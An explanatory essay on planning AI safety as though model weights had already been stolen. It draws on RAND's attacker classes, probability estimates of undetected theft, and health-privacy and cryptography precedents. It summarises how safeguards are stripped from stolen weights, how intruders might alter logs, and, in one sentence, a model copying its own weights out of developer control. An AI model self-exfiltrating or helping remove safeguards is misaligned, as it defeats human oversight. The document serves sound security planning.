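# Planning AI safety as if poorly secured model weights had already been stolen

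## What an attacker gains by taking model weights, and who the attackers are

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large language model, and they hold what the model has learned. A developer stores them as files and loads them onto specialised chips to run the model. Anyone else with the files and enough computing power can also run the model, and can alter it. Frontier models (the most capable of their time) may help with things a developer does not want strangers doing, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen, so developers add filters and monitoring. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

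Developers can rarely prove that their model weights have not been stolen. Presumed exposure is a planning rule for this situation. If a developer cannot show that its security would stop a given kind of attacker, it assesses the model's risks as if that attacker already had the weights. To apply the rule, a developer has to know what an attacker gains from having a copy and who might try to steal one.

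### A copy that nobody can recall

Training a model costs far more than running it, so a thief who takes the weights avoids most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that someone who already had the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, a dollar buys about 150,000 words. The thief would also need chips and the model's architecture (the plan for how the weights fit together), though RAND notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A thief with only a handful of servers would have the model's full ability but could not run thousands of copies at once, as the developer can.

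Once someone else has the weights, the developer has no technical control over that copy, and the holder can duplicate it freely. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; its notes cite press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places models on a spectrum of access, from internal use through hosted products to full public release, and treats a developer's decision as irreversible once others get the weights. Theft has the same irreversible effect without the developer deciding to release the model.

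### Which protections stay behind

Most people use a frontier model through served access, which means they type into the developer's app, or their software calls the developer's programming interface, and the weights stay on the developer's machines. Every request passes through those machines, so a classifier, usually a smaller model that flags dangerous content, can read it before the main model does, and another can read the answer before the user does. Staff can search the traffic for patterns that don't show up in any single message, close an account, fix a weakness for all users at once, or switch the model off. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes a case in which people had used Anthropic's model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic said it banned and reported accounts that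 misused its AI, and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls these protections system-level safeguards because they are part of the system around the model. A stolen copy has none of them. It sends no traffic to the developer, so the developer cannot filter requests, ban accounts or deliver a fix.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction. It separates unauthorised access, where someone with no right to be in the system breaks in, from unauthorised use, where someone abuses access that the developer granted. Stealing weights is unauthorised access, while jailbreaking, or wording a request to get around the model's refusals, is unauthorised use. A developer can be very good at catching jailbreakers and still have a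 network that a competent intruder could easily breach.

Some protections are part of the weights, so a stolen copy comes with them. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Another is filtering the training data. If the developer left out documents on nerve-agent synthesis, the copy lacks whatever those documents would have taught it.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove its refusals. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers have done so by fine-tuning, a short round of further training, with relatively few examples and no loss of capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists other methods, including editing the model directly, pruning parts of it and merging it with another model, and finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against all of them. Justin Cappos,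 a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on a model in other people's hands are "effectively meaningless". That is close to right for refusals. Knowledge the model lacks is harder to restore, because the thief has to find the material and train the model on it, though how long that would hold back a determined thief is a separate question.

Much of the evidence about stolen copies comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. This evidence somewhat understates the risk from stolen closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and that stolen closed weights would carry similar risks "but potentially without any of the mitigations". A developer planning an open release knows that people can run the model without its filters and can test and prepare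 the weights accordingly, while one that expects to serve the model from its own machines may have put most of its effort into the filters.

### What the weights are worth to a thief

An attacker who steals model weights gains the model's capabilities without doing the research that produced them. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival state could erase years of technological advantage this way, and that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. Banerjee is more sceptical about the gains in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written. It argues that selling access to a stolen model would make little money, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts even that, because the buyer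 would get a short lead if openly published models trail the frontier by only a couple of months.

Banerjee gives more weight to the theft of an unreleased model. Suppose a company's newest internal model makes the company's AI research five times as fast (Banerjee's hypothetical figure). A lagging state that stole the model could speed up its own programme by the same factor, at least if it had enough chips. This matters for the planning rule because some attackers would most want to steal a model before its launch, when the developer may not have finished its safety assessment.

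It is less clear how much a thief would learn about *building* models. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture and little else. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study on protecting the techniques behind AI progress, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that access to weights can also expose some of the innovations that went into them. They still treat techniques and weights as separate assets, because an employee can give away a technique in a short conversation but could not pass on a terabyte of weights that way.

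Misuse is the most important motive for safety planning. Attackers could use a stolen model for surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons work once it no longer refuses. Banerjee also mentions activists who might publish the weights out of conviction, and the model itself, which might copy its weights to machines outside the developer's control. RAND's scale of attackers does not include that last possibility.

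### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* defines the terms that people in this field use to describe how well a model is protected, and from whom. Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote it after interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sort attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. They match each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions unchanged in July 2026.

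| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Example actor | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
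| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Well-known criminal hacker group; disgruntled employee | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Foreign intelligence agency | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
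| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority target | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations |

The claims in the last column get weaker at higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart only *most* standard operations, and an SL5 system can only plausibly be claimed to thwart its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be reached with the products then on the market. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

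What "most" means in practice also depends on the number of attempts. By RAND's definition, each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all its targets. To take an invented figure, if each operation had a one-in-twenty chance of success, a state that made twenty independent attempts on the same developer would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND likewise notes that its own feasibility scores describe a single operation, so repeated attempts would raise the chance of success.

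The study also lists 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine groups. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The routes often work independently, so spending on network defence won't stop a bribed engineer or protect a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less secure server. Eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them.

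### The rule and a plain case

Under the planning rule, a developer should treat its model as already stolen by every attacker class that it cannot show its security would stop. For each class from OC1 to OC5, if the developer has shown that its security would stop that class, it assesses the harm the class could do through served access with safeguards in place. Otherwise, it assesses the harm the class could do with a stolen copy.

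RAND defined each class as having all the capacities of those below it, so a developer whose security fails against OC3 cannot claim to stop OC4. In practice, the exercise is to find the highest class that the security demonstrably stops and presume exposure to every class above it.

Suppose a developer has good evidence for SL3 and none for SL4. This would match what some companies promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers commit to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. These commitments don't show what security developers have achieved, which needs separate examination. Suppose also that the developer's model, with its filters off, is good at finding exploitable flaws in the software that runs power grids.

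When assessing the risk from a criminal gang, the developer may count its classifiers, its monitoring and its power to close accounts as protection. The assessor asks how much help the gang could get despite them. These safeguards don't protect against a foreign intelligence service that runs the model on its own servers. The assessor has to assume that the service has fine-tuned the model to drop its refusals, and perhaps trained it further on the service's own hacking tools, and ask how much this would add to what the service can already do. A test showing that the classifier blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests is therefore evidence only about the risk from the gang.

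The second estimate could still be low. An intelligence service already employs skilled hackers, so the model may give it little uplift, meaning little ability that it lacked before. But the service's copy may leak or be passed on, and the assessment would then have to include the gang again, this time with no filter to block its requests.

Presumed exposure is an assumption used in the assessment, not a claim that a theft has happened, and better evidence about security can remove it. The closest official guidance is the NIST draft, which recommends that developers who would rely on a model's confidentiality to manage misuse risk build it only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, and that they adjust or halt development if that risk rises. Presumed exposure instead lets development continue but gives the developer no credit for safeguards that a thief would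 leave behind. RAND calls planning for harm after a theft important but leaves it outside the scope of its study.

A developer first has to decide whether to assume its model weights have been stolen unless it can show they are secure. If it does, it works out which kinds of attackers could have the weights, then estimates what misuse a stolen copy would make possible and how likely the copy is to escape human control. It uses those estimates to choose safeguards that would still work after theft, set thresholds for training, internal use and release, and decide how much to spend on security.

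### Why silence is weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Developers might therefore object that no frontier model is known to have been stolen. The report's finding is consistent with the one or two leaks reported by RAND only if a leak is different from a theft. The same passage does, however, record other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

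A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer learns of the theft only if it catches the intruder or if the copy turns up somewhere. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state also has reasons to keep a theft secret. According to Banerjee, exposure would harm it diplomatically and would probably lead developers to tighten their security, which would foil the next attempt.

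Hearing nothing about a theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer puts the chance of a past theft at 20 per cent, and that four in five such thefts would still be secret today. Hearing nothing then lowers the estimate to about 17 per cent. The result depends heavily on who the thief is. Activists who post weights online reveal the theft by doing so, which makes the absence of a post good evidence that they have not succeeded, but almost no evidence about whether an intelligence service has.

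A developer's own logs can be better evidence of whether its weights have been stolen than the absence of public reports. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice. But an intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to reach the logs. RAND's benchmarks include hardware protection for monitoring logs only from SL4, so a state intruder may be able to edit an SL3 developer's logs to hide a theft.

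## Whether to presume exposure until security is demonstrated

A developer that cannot tell whether anyone has copied its weights must still plan on some assumption. It could treat the weights as secure until it learns of a theft. It could presume that each class of attacker has the weights until it can show that its security would stop that class. Or it could estimate how likely each class is to have the weights and weight the possible harm by that likelihood.

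### What developers assume now

Rules about incidents usually treat weights as secure until someone finds a theft. Anthropic's (2026) framework of proposals for AI regulation defines a "critical safety incident" to include the unauthorised exfiltration of a model's weights (copying them out of the developer's systems). A duty based on this definition begins only after a theft, and in practice only once the developer knows about it. Treating weights as secure until then makes sense for reporting, since nobody can report a theft they haven't noticed. It is a much weaker assumption for planning, and nobody seems to defend it for that purpose. But a developer makes this assumption by default if its risk assessment leaves out undetected theft.

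Developers' safety documents mostly treat theft as a matter of probability, but they describe that probability in words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes security measures that "reduce the likelihood" of someone taking the weights. Under an early Anthropic policy, quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), non-state attackers had to be "unlikely" to steal the weights, and states should not be able to do so "without significant expense". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk that its models help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and lists controls against weight theft among the company's protections. None of these statements gives a numerical probability of theft by any attacker. A reader cannot tell whether "unlikely" means 2 per cent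 or 20 per cent, and a difference of that size can change what a developer ought to do.

No frontier developer appears to have adopted presumed exposure as a general rule. The closest statements come from researchers. *AuthNet* (2024) presents a design for protecting neural networks against a thief who already has the model's files, perhaps through a break-in or an accomplice on the staff, and who can inspect the model and train it further. The design aims to make the model useless to that thief "despite having been already stolen". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* argues that a leak of sufficiently dangerous weights would be disastrous unless someone invents safety training that no future fine-tuning could undo. Both start from theft, but neither gives a developer a way to decide which attackers it can stop worrying about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommends in *AI models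 can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies secure their weights before they develop more powerful models. A developer could follow that order without ever assessing what a thief would do with the model it already has.

### How much silence tells a developer

A developer that estimates the probability that its weights have been stolen has to decide how much the absence of an alarm should reassure it. Let p be the probability that some attacker has taken the weights, before the developer considers whether it has seen any sign of theft. Let d be the probability that it would have noticed such a theft by now. Assume for simplicity that there are no false alarms.

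A developer can have no alert for two reasons. Either there was no theft, which has probability 1 − p, or there was one and the developer missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd. The probability of theft given no alert is the missed thefts as a share of that total:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20 per cent and d is 50 per cent, then out of 1,000 developers in the same position, 200 would have had their weights stolen and 100 of those would have noticed. Of the 900 developers with no alert, 100 would have had their weights stolen, or 11.1 per cent. If d were 90 per cent, the figure would be 20 of the 820 developers with no alert, or 2.4 per cent.

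| Probability of theft before considering alerts (p) | No alert, d = 10% | No alert, d = 50% | No alert, d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

A developer with poor detection learns almost nothing from finding no evidence of theft. False alarms make this worse, because a security team that dismisses hundreds of alerts may also dismiss a real one and miss the theft.

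A developer has to do the calculation separately for each attacker class. Suppose that criminals have stolen the weights of 100 of the 1,000 developers and a state has stolen the weights of another 100. The developers notice 90 per cent of the criminal thefts and 10 per cent of the state's, or half of all the thefts. Again, 900 developers have no alert, and 100 of those have lost their weights, 10 to criminals and 90 to the state. A developer that used only the average detection rate would get the right total but miss that most of the remaining risk comes from the state.

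### Why nobody knows the detection rate

To measure d directly, a developer would have to count all the thefts, including those it missed. It can partly estimate d by hiring a red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) and recording how often its staff notice the attacks. The results are decent evidence about attackers who use similar methods but poor evidence about OC5, because a company can't hire a team to use methods it doesn't know about.

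One such method, used against iPhones, has become public. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by the head of the non-profit Palisade Research, describes the tool, which the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments. The attacker sent a message that the iPhone processed and then deleted, and could then record through the phone and read its messages. The owner did not have to click on anything and saw no sign of the attack.

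The same talk claims that most attacks by states are never detected, because most of the names on target lists in leaked US National Security Agency records never appear in public disclosures. This fits the RAND experts' statement that few such attacks become public, but it gives no value for d. A company that finds a foreign agency in its network may well keep quiet about it, and being on a target list does not mean the attack worked.

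The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that governments have access to classified threat intelligence that AI developers lack. A developer may therefore be unable to estimate p or d for a foreign intelligence service, even if officials in its own country could make a reasonable attempt.

Developers can also miss much less capable intruders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an Anthropic API key, and used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, running without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the access in April 2026 from an outside tip, and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights,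 and copying terabytes of them might have been easier to notice than ordinary use of a model. The case is still a reason not to assume a high d merely because the attacker is an amateur.

For some thieves, d should be high. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase. If another organisation published a suspicious model or sold access to it, the developer could enter the passphrase to check whether the model was its own. This works only if the developer can send the model a message, so it is unlikely to catch an intelligence agency that keeps its copy on a private network.

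Detection also takes time. RAND found that most advanced intrusions run for years before discovery, which implies that d is lowest for a developer's newest model, usually its most capable one. A clean record is therefore the weakest evidence against theft for that model.

### When planning for theft is worth the cost

A developer should plan for theft of its model weights when the probability of theft, multiplied by the loss that planning would avert, exceeds the cost of planning. This can be true even when theft is unlikely. The loss averted is usually much smaller than the total harm a thief could do, since no plan prevents all of it.

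Suppose, using invented figures, that a class of attackers with a stolen copy of the model would be expected to cause $2 billion of harm. The developer could halve that harm by spending $50 million before release to test the model without its refusals and remove some dangerous knowledge. This work would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model were stolen, so it pays for itself if the probability of theft is above 5 per cent.

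With p at 20 per cent, a developer that would notice half of all thefts should do the work, because the 11.1 per cent chance of an undetected theft is above the threshold. At a 90 per cent detection rate, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent and the work costs more than it is worth. The break-even value of d is about 79 per cent, so a developer that wants to skip the work needs good reason to think it would have noticed about four in five thefts by that attacker class. It might have good reason to think so for a criminal gang, but it is hard to see what evidence it could offer for a foreign intelligence service. If the work cost only $10 million, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, and the developer would have to notice about 96 per cent of thefts to justify skipping it.

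These calculations cover only thefts that have already happened. The lack of any sign of a past theft does not make a theft next year less likely, unless it reflects good security. If the developer with a 2.4 per cent chance of a past theft also faces a 20 per cent chance that the same attacker will get the weights over the coming year, the chance that the attacker will have them by the end of the year is about 22 per cent, far above the 5 per cent threshold. An assessment that runs until the model stops being dangerous has to use this larger figure.

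The test works best when the developer applies it to one measure at a time. Testing a model with its refusals removed is cheap, so a small chance of theft justifies it. Cancelling a model could mean losing hundreds of millions of dollars in income and whatever good the model would have done, so justifying it takes a higher probability of theft or a much larger harm. A developer could reasonably presume theft when it chooses its safety tests but still use probabilities when it decides whether to cancel. If a measure would make no difference to a thief who already has the model, it averts no loss, and the developer shouldn't pay for it, however likely the theft.

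The harm from stolen weights is the hardest quantity to estimate. People who disagree about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic may estimate expected losses that differ by a factor of a thousand, and better theft detection won't settle that disagreement. But when the possible losses are very large, planning becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of theft, so it matters more that a developer can't rule theft out.

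### Who has to produce the evidence

The presumption matters when the probability of theft, the harm or the cost for each attacker is unknown or disputed. It determines who has to supply these numbers and what everyone assumes until they do. A developer that knew all three could apply the test and act on the result without a presumption.

The developer has nearly all the evidence about its own security, including its logs, its red-team results and its list of everyone who can reach the weights. It also benefits from a low estimate of the risk of theft, which lets it release a model sooner and count its filters as protection against more attackers. If outsiders had to show that the security was inadequate, they would need records that the developer controls and has reason to withhold. It makes more sense for the developer to have to show that its security is adequate.

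The default also affects how hard a developer looks for theft. If a developer may treat its weights as secure until someone finds a theft, it benefits from weak monitoring, which finds fewer thefts. If it may use its own probability estimates, it can choose a convenient value of d that nobody can check. If its weights are presumed exposed, a lack of evidence counts against it, so it has a reason to collect evidence of security.

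Requiring a developer to demonstrate security means little if the developer alone decides whether it has done so. In a related area, Anthropic's February report rated the risk from AI that automates research and development "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from the company, concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The review was not about weight theft, and a poorly supported rating may still be correct. But most readers of Anthropic's report could not have seen the private material that the reviewers used.

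### Precedents in health privacy, network security and cryptography

US health-privacy law has moved from something like "secure until shown otherwise" to a presumption of breach. Bloomberg Law recounts that an interim rule of 2009 let health-care organisations decide not to notify patients of a data incident that appeared to pose no significant risk of harm. The law firm Verrill says in its *Benefits Law Update* that this test seems to have set a higher bar for notification, or left more "wiggle room", than the regulators intended. The regulators replaced the test in 2013. The current text, in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, treats any impermissible access to or disclosure of patient data as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates "a low probability" that the data has been compromised.

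The organisation has to consider at least four things: how sensitive the data is, who got access to it, whether that person acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk since. It also carries the burden of proof. HHS's *FACT SHEET*, guidance from the US health department, applies the rule to ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. The department presumes a breach when the encrypted files include unsecured patient records. A hospital can rebut this by identifying the exact malware, tracing its communications with the attacker's servers and checking whether it spread. It has to keep the records that support its conclusion.

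Much of this would carry over to model weights. An organisation has to show only a low probability of compromise, which is more realistic than proving that nothing happened. It can also avoid the presumption by encrypting data in an approved way. In the department's example, the theft of a properly encrypted laptop that is switched off triggers no presumption. The presumption does apply if ransomware strikes the same laptop while its owner is logged in, because the laptop is then decrypting files for anyone using it. Weights pose a similar problem because a developer can encrypt them in storage but ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model.

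The health rule, however, applies only after a known incident. A hospital with terrible security but no sign of an intruder does not have to tell patients that someone may have read their records, whereas presumed exposure would apply to an AI developer in that position. The required response is also much less demanding in health care, where the organisation mainly has to send notices, while an AI developer might have to rework or delay a model. A narrower rule for AI would follow the health precedent more closely. It would presume that an intruder known to have reached the machines holding the weights had copied them, unless the developer could show otherwise. This rule would be easier to defend than the general version, but it would not cover intrusions that the developer never noticed.

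Organisations can follow the network security principle "assume breach" without knowing of, or claiming, a break-in. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes an approach that treats a company's own network as if an attacker were already inside. Traditional security works like an airport checkpoint, letting people move freely once they have passed through. Under zero trust, a system checks each request close to the file or service requested, considering who is asking, from what device and with what permissions. It does not trust a request just because it comes from the company's network.

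Zero trust, as Rose and colleagues describe it, aims to prevent unauthorised access and stop intruders moving from one machine to another. It assumes that the attacker has not yet taken the data and that every check still runs on systems the defender controls. Presumed exposure starts later, when the thief has the file on a machine where none of those checks run. Zero trust is therefore more useful for protecting the weights, and so for rebutting the presumption of exposure, than for deciding what to do about a stolen copy.

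Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key, a short secret that users can replace. Cryptographers have followed Kerckhoffs's principle ever since, and they publish their designs so that others can look for flaws. By the same principle, AI developers should not rely on safety measures that work only while the model stays secret.

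Ordinary model weights have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. A thief who has them needs nothing more from the developer, and the developer cannot lock the thief out by changing its own copy. *AuthNet* tries to create a key by training a network to give correct answers only when the input contains a secret token. The paper does not study how to protect the token, but suggests using specialised secure computing. A thief who reached the developer's servers might find the token there too, and then the model would work normally.

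Each precedent supports a different part of the rule. Health-privacy law puts the burden of proof on the organisation that holds the evidence, defenders using zero trust plan for an attack without waiting for signs of one, and cryptographers plan for an enemy who has the system. None combines all three, so precedent alone cannot justify presuming exposure.

### Objections to the presumption

Besides the worry that it would make security spending pointless, another objection to the rule is that it replaces uncertainty with false precision. A developer that puts the chance of theft at 10 per cent would plan as if it were 100. But the presumption is a scenario to plan for, not an estimate of how likely theft is. An architect designing fire exits imagines the building on fire without believing that it is. The objection does hold if the developer treats theft as certain when adding up expected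 harms, since this would overstate the expected harm from theft tenfold. That calculation should use probabilities, though a figure such as 11.1 per cent can also be falsely precise when nobody knows whether d is 10 per cent or 90.

The rule could also exaggerate the danger and keep useful models from the public. How serious that problem is depends on the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reported in April 2025 that, on early evidence, existing frontier models did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. Presuming theft changes little for models like that, because a stolen copy isn't dangerous enough to matter. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude Opus 4.6 as having high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, and was using classifiers and controls against theft to reduce the risk. For a model of that kind, the rule means that the classifiers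 can't be counted as protection against any attacker who might steal it.

Presuming exposure will sometimes delay or block a model that would have done more good than harm. The decision test should count those lost benefits against planning for theft, and they may well outweigh the harm avoided, particularly if the likely attackers would gain little from the model. The presumption is much easier to defend as a requirement to work out what a thief could do before deciding than as an automatic ban.

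Nobody can fully demonstrate security, because no test rules out an unknown flaw. A strict reading would therefore presume every developer exposed to every attacker forever. A workable rule needs a lower standard, such as the "low probability" in health-privacy law. With good evidence, a developer could plausibly meet that standard for criminals and most insiders, but probably not for the most capable states (OC5). SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and according to the Palisade talk, which cited RAND's work, the necessary research might take five years. A presumption that developers cannot rebut gives them no reason to collect evidence, so it loses its main advantage against these states. It becomes a fixed assumption, and a developer has to justify each measure by the decision test alone.

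The presumption may also reward developers who hide their weaknesses. A company that has to demonstrate its security could run ten red-team exercises and publish only the one that went well, which might satisfy a rule that penalises missing evidence. US health-privacy law addresses a similar temptation. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence", and it treats the organisation as knowing whatever any employee knows, except the person responsible for the breach. An AI rule could likewise require developers to disclose every test they commission, including failed ones. But full publication would help attackers, and METR accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security. An outside reviewer would therefore have to see the failed tests in confidence, and the public would have to trust the reviewer.

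## Working out which attackers could have the weights

A developer can use a table with a row for each class of attacker to work out which classes its security would stop. It first lists every copy of the weights and who holds it. For each class, it then finds the holder that those attackers could most easily rob, compares that holder's defences with what the attackers can do, and records the evidence. It marks the class as stopped, not stopped or unknown, and treats the weights as exposed to any class marked unknown.

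### Listing every copy

The list includes the clusters of machines that train the model and those that serve it to customers, as well as backups, researchers' test copies, and installations at government agencies or business partners. Old checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training, belong on it if they are capable enough to be dangerous. So do versions compressed to run on cheaper hardware, since a smaller file is easier to steal. The list also includes encrypted copies and whoever holds the keys.

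Many copies of a developer's weights may be in buildings the developer doesn't own. Oliver Habryka argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers run them. He infers from the regions where customers can use Claude that Amazon and Google hold its weights in many data centres, and that Microsoft would hold them too under a partnership announced in November 2025.

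Theft is more likely with several holders than with the weakest one alone. Suppose a criminal group has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the weakest holder in a given year, and a 2 per cent chance of stealing them from each of two others. If the chances are independent, the group's chance of stealing them from at least one holder is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.98), or 13.6 per cent. Bringing the weakest holder up to the standard of the others would cut this to 5.9 per cent, and deleting its copy would cut it to 4 per cent.

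Which holder of the weights is weakest can depend on the attacker. A gang working remotely would look for a partner with a badly run network, while a government could send police to a data centre on its own territory. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret, but warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within their borders. A developer that keeps weights abroad should therefore assess the host government as a separate attacker.

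### Comparing defences with attackers

RAND scored the feasibility of each of its 38 attack routes for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). An assessor can take the routes that RAND considers feasible for a class and check each holder's defences against them. But RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic (SL1) security, and it counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reached them. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that theft from a well-defended developer is likely.

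Estimates of what an attack would cost can also lead an assessor to rule out too many attackers. RAND points out that states build attack tools once and use them repeatedly, so the extra cost of another attack is much lower. If a way to take over a computer through its Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, an assessor who counts that full amount against one target might wrongly conclude that few attackers would spend it.

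The comparison is least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the classes that RAND's experts disagreed about most. They differed particularly over side-channel attacks, which can read secrets from a machine's stray emissions, and over which attackers have a large supply of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about). RAND's scores fall roughly in the middle of these opinions. The SL4 and SL5 checklists are compromises among experts who disagree about what the attackers can do, so completing one is weaker evidence of security than completing the SL3 checklist.

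The assessor can then mark each class:

- **Stopped:** good evidence shows that the class has only a low probability of getting the weights from any holder.
- **Not stopped:** an attack of this kind has worked, in a test or a real break-in, or the developer doesn't claim to stop it.
- **Unknown:** the developer claims to stop the class, but the evidence is too weak to tell.

The last two count equally as exposure when the developer estimates harm, but they are worth separating because the developer may need only a better test for an unknown class, while it needs better defences against a class it can't stop. Each mark should come with a date, the holders it applies to and the name of whoever produced the evidence.

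### Ranking the evidence

A developer's own statement that its security is adequate is the weakest evidence, though it is more useful if it includes details that someone could check. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, including preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Stealing two terabytes would take a little over two days at 10 megabytes a second but about 230 days at 100 kilobytes a second, which would give the security team far longer to notice. Anthropic doesn't give the limits, so a reader can't tell how much protection they provide.

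Certification is somewhat stronger evidence, because an outside assessor has checked the company's security. Anthropic's certificates include ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, which cover whether a company has suitable security controls and follows them. Many ordinary businesses hold the same ones. These certificates are reasonable evidence against careless mistakes, but they don't show that a well-funded criminal group would fail to steal the weights.

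In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in, usually with limits on their time and on the systems they may touch. If they reach the weights, the assessor can mark that class of attacker as not stopped. If they fail, the developer learns much less. Testers with a one-in-four chance of success on each independent attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

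Red-teaming is better evidence when the team has the resources of the attacker it imitates. A company could hire a team that matches RAND's definition of OC3. Because OC3 includes insiders, a second exercise should start with an ordinary employee's account. Few companies would pay for a team on the scale of OC4, and a private team would still lack a state's powers. A government agency might be able to run a realistic OC4 test.

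An independent audit can be the strongest evidence if the auditor sees all the earlier tests, checks the list of copies and can order new attacks. But companies also call much narrower reviews audits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could pass such a review without the reviewer checking whether anyone could steal the weights. The policy separately called for independent testing by expert red-teamers, which would be better evidence. An audit based only on documents is probably weaker evidence than a good red-team exercise.

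### What is public about the leading developers

Anthropic protects its more dangerous models under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The security part is meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic intends to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Its list excludes states that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing.

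The table below applies the marks to ASL-3 as Anthropic described it in May 2025, using only public evidence.

| Attacker | In scope? | Public evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2: amateurs and lone professionals | Yes | Certificates, penetration tests, named controls | Stopped, with moderate confidence |
| OC3: criminal groups and corporate spies | Mostly | The same, plus outside audits of the design | Unknown |
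| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Yes | Named controls, such as approval by a second person | Unknown |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | No | No claim to stop them | Not stopped |
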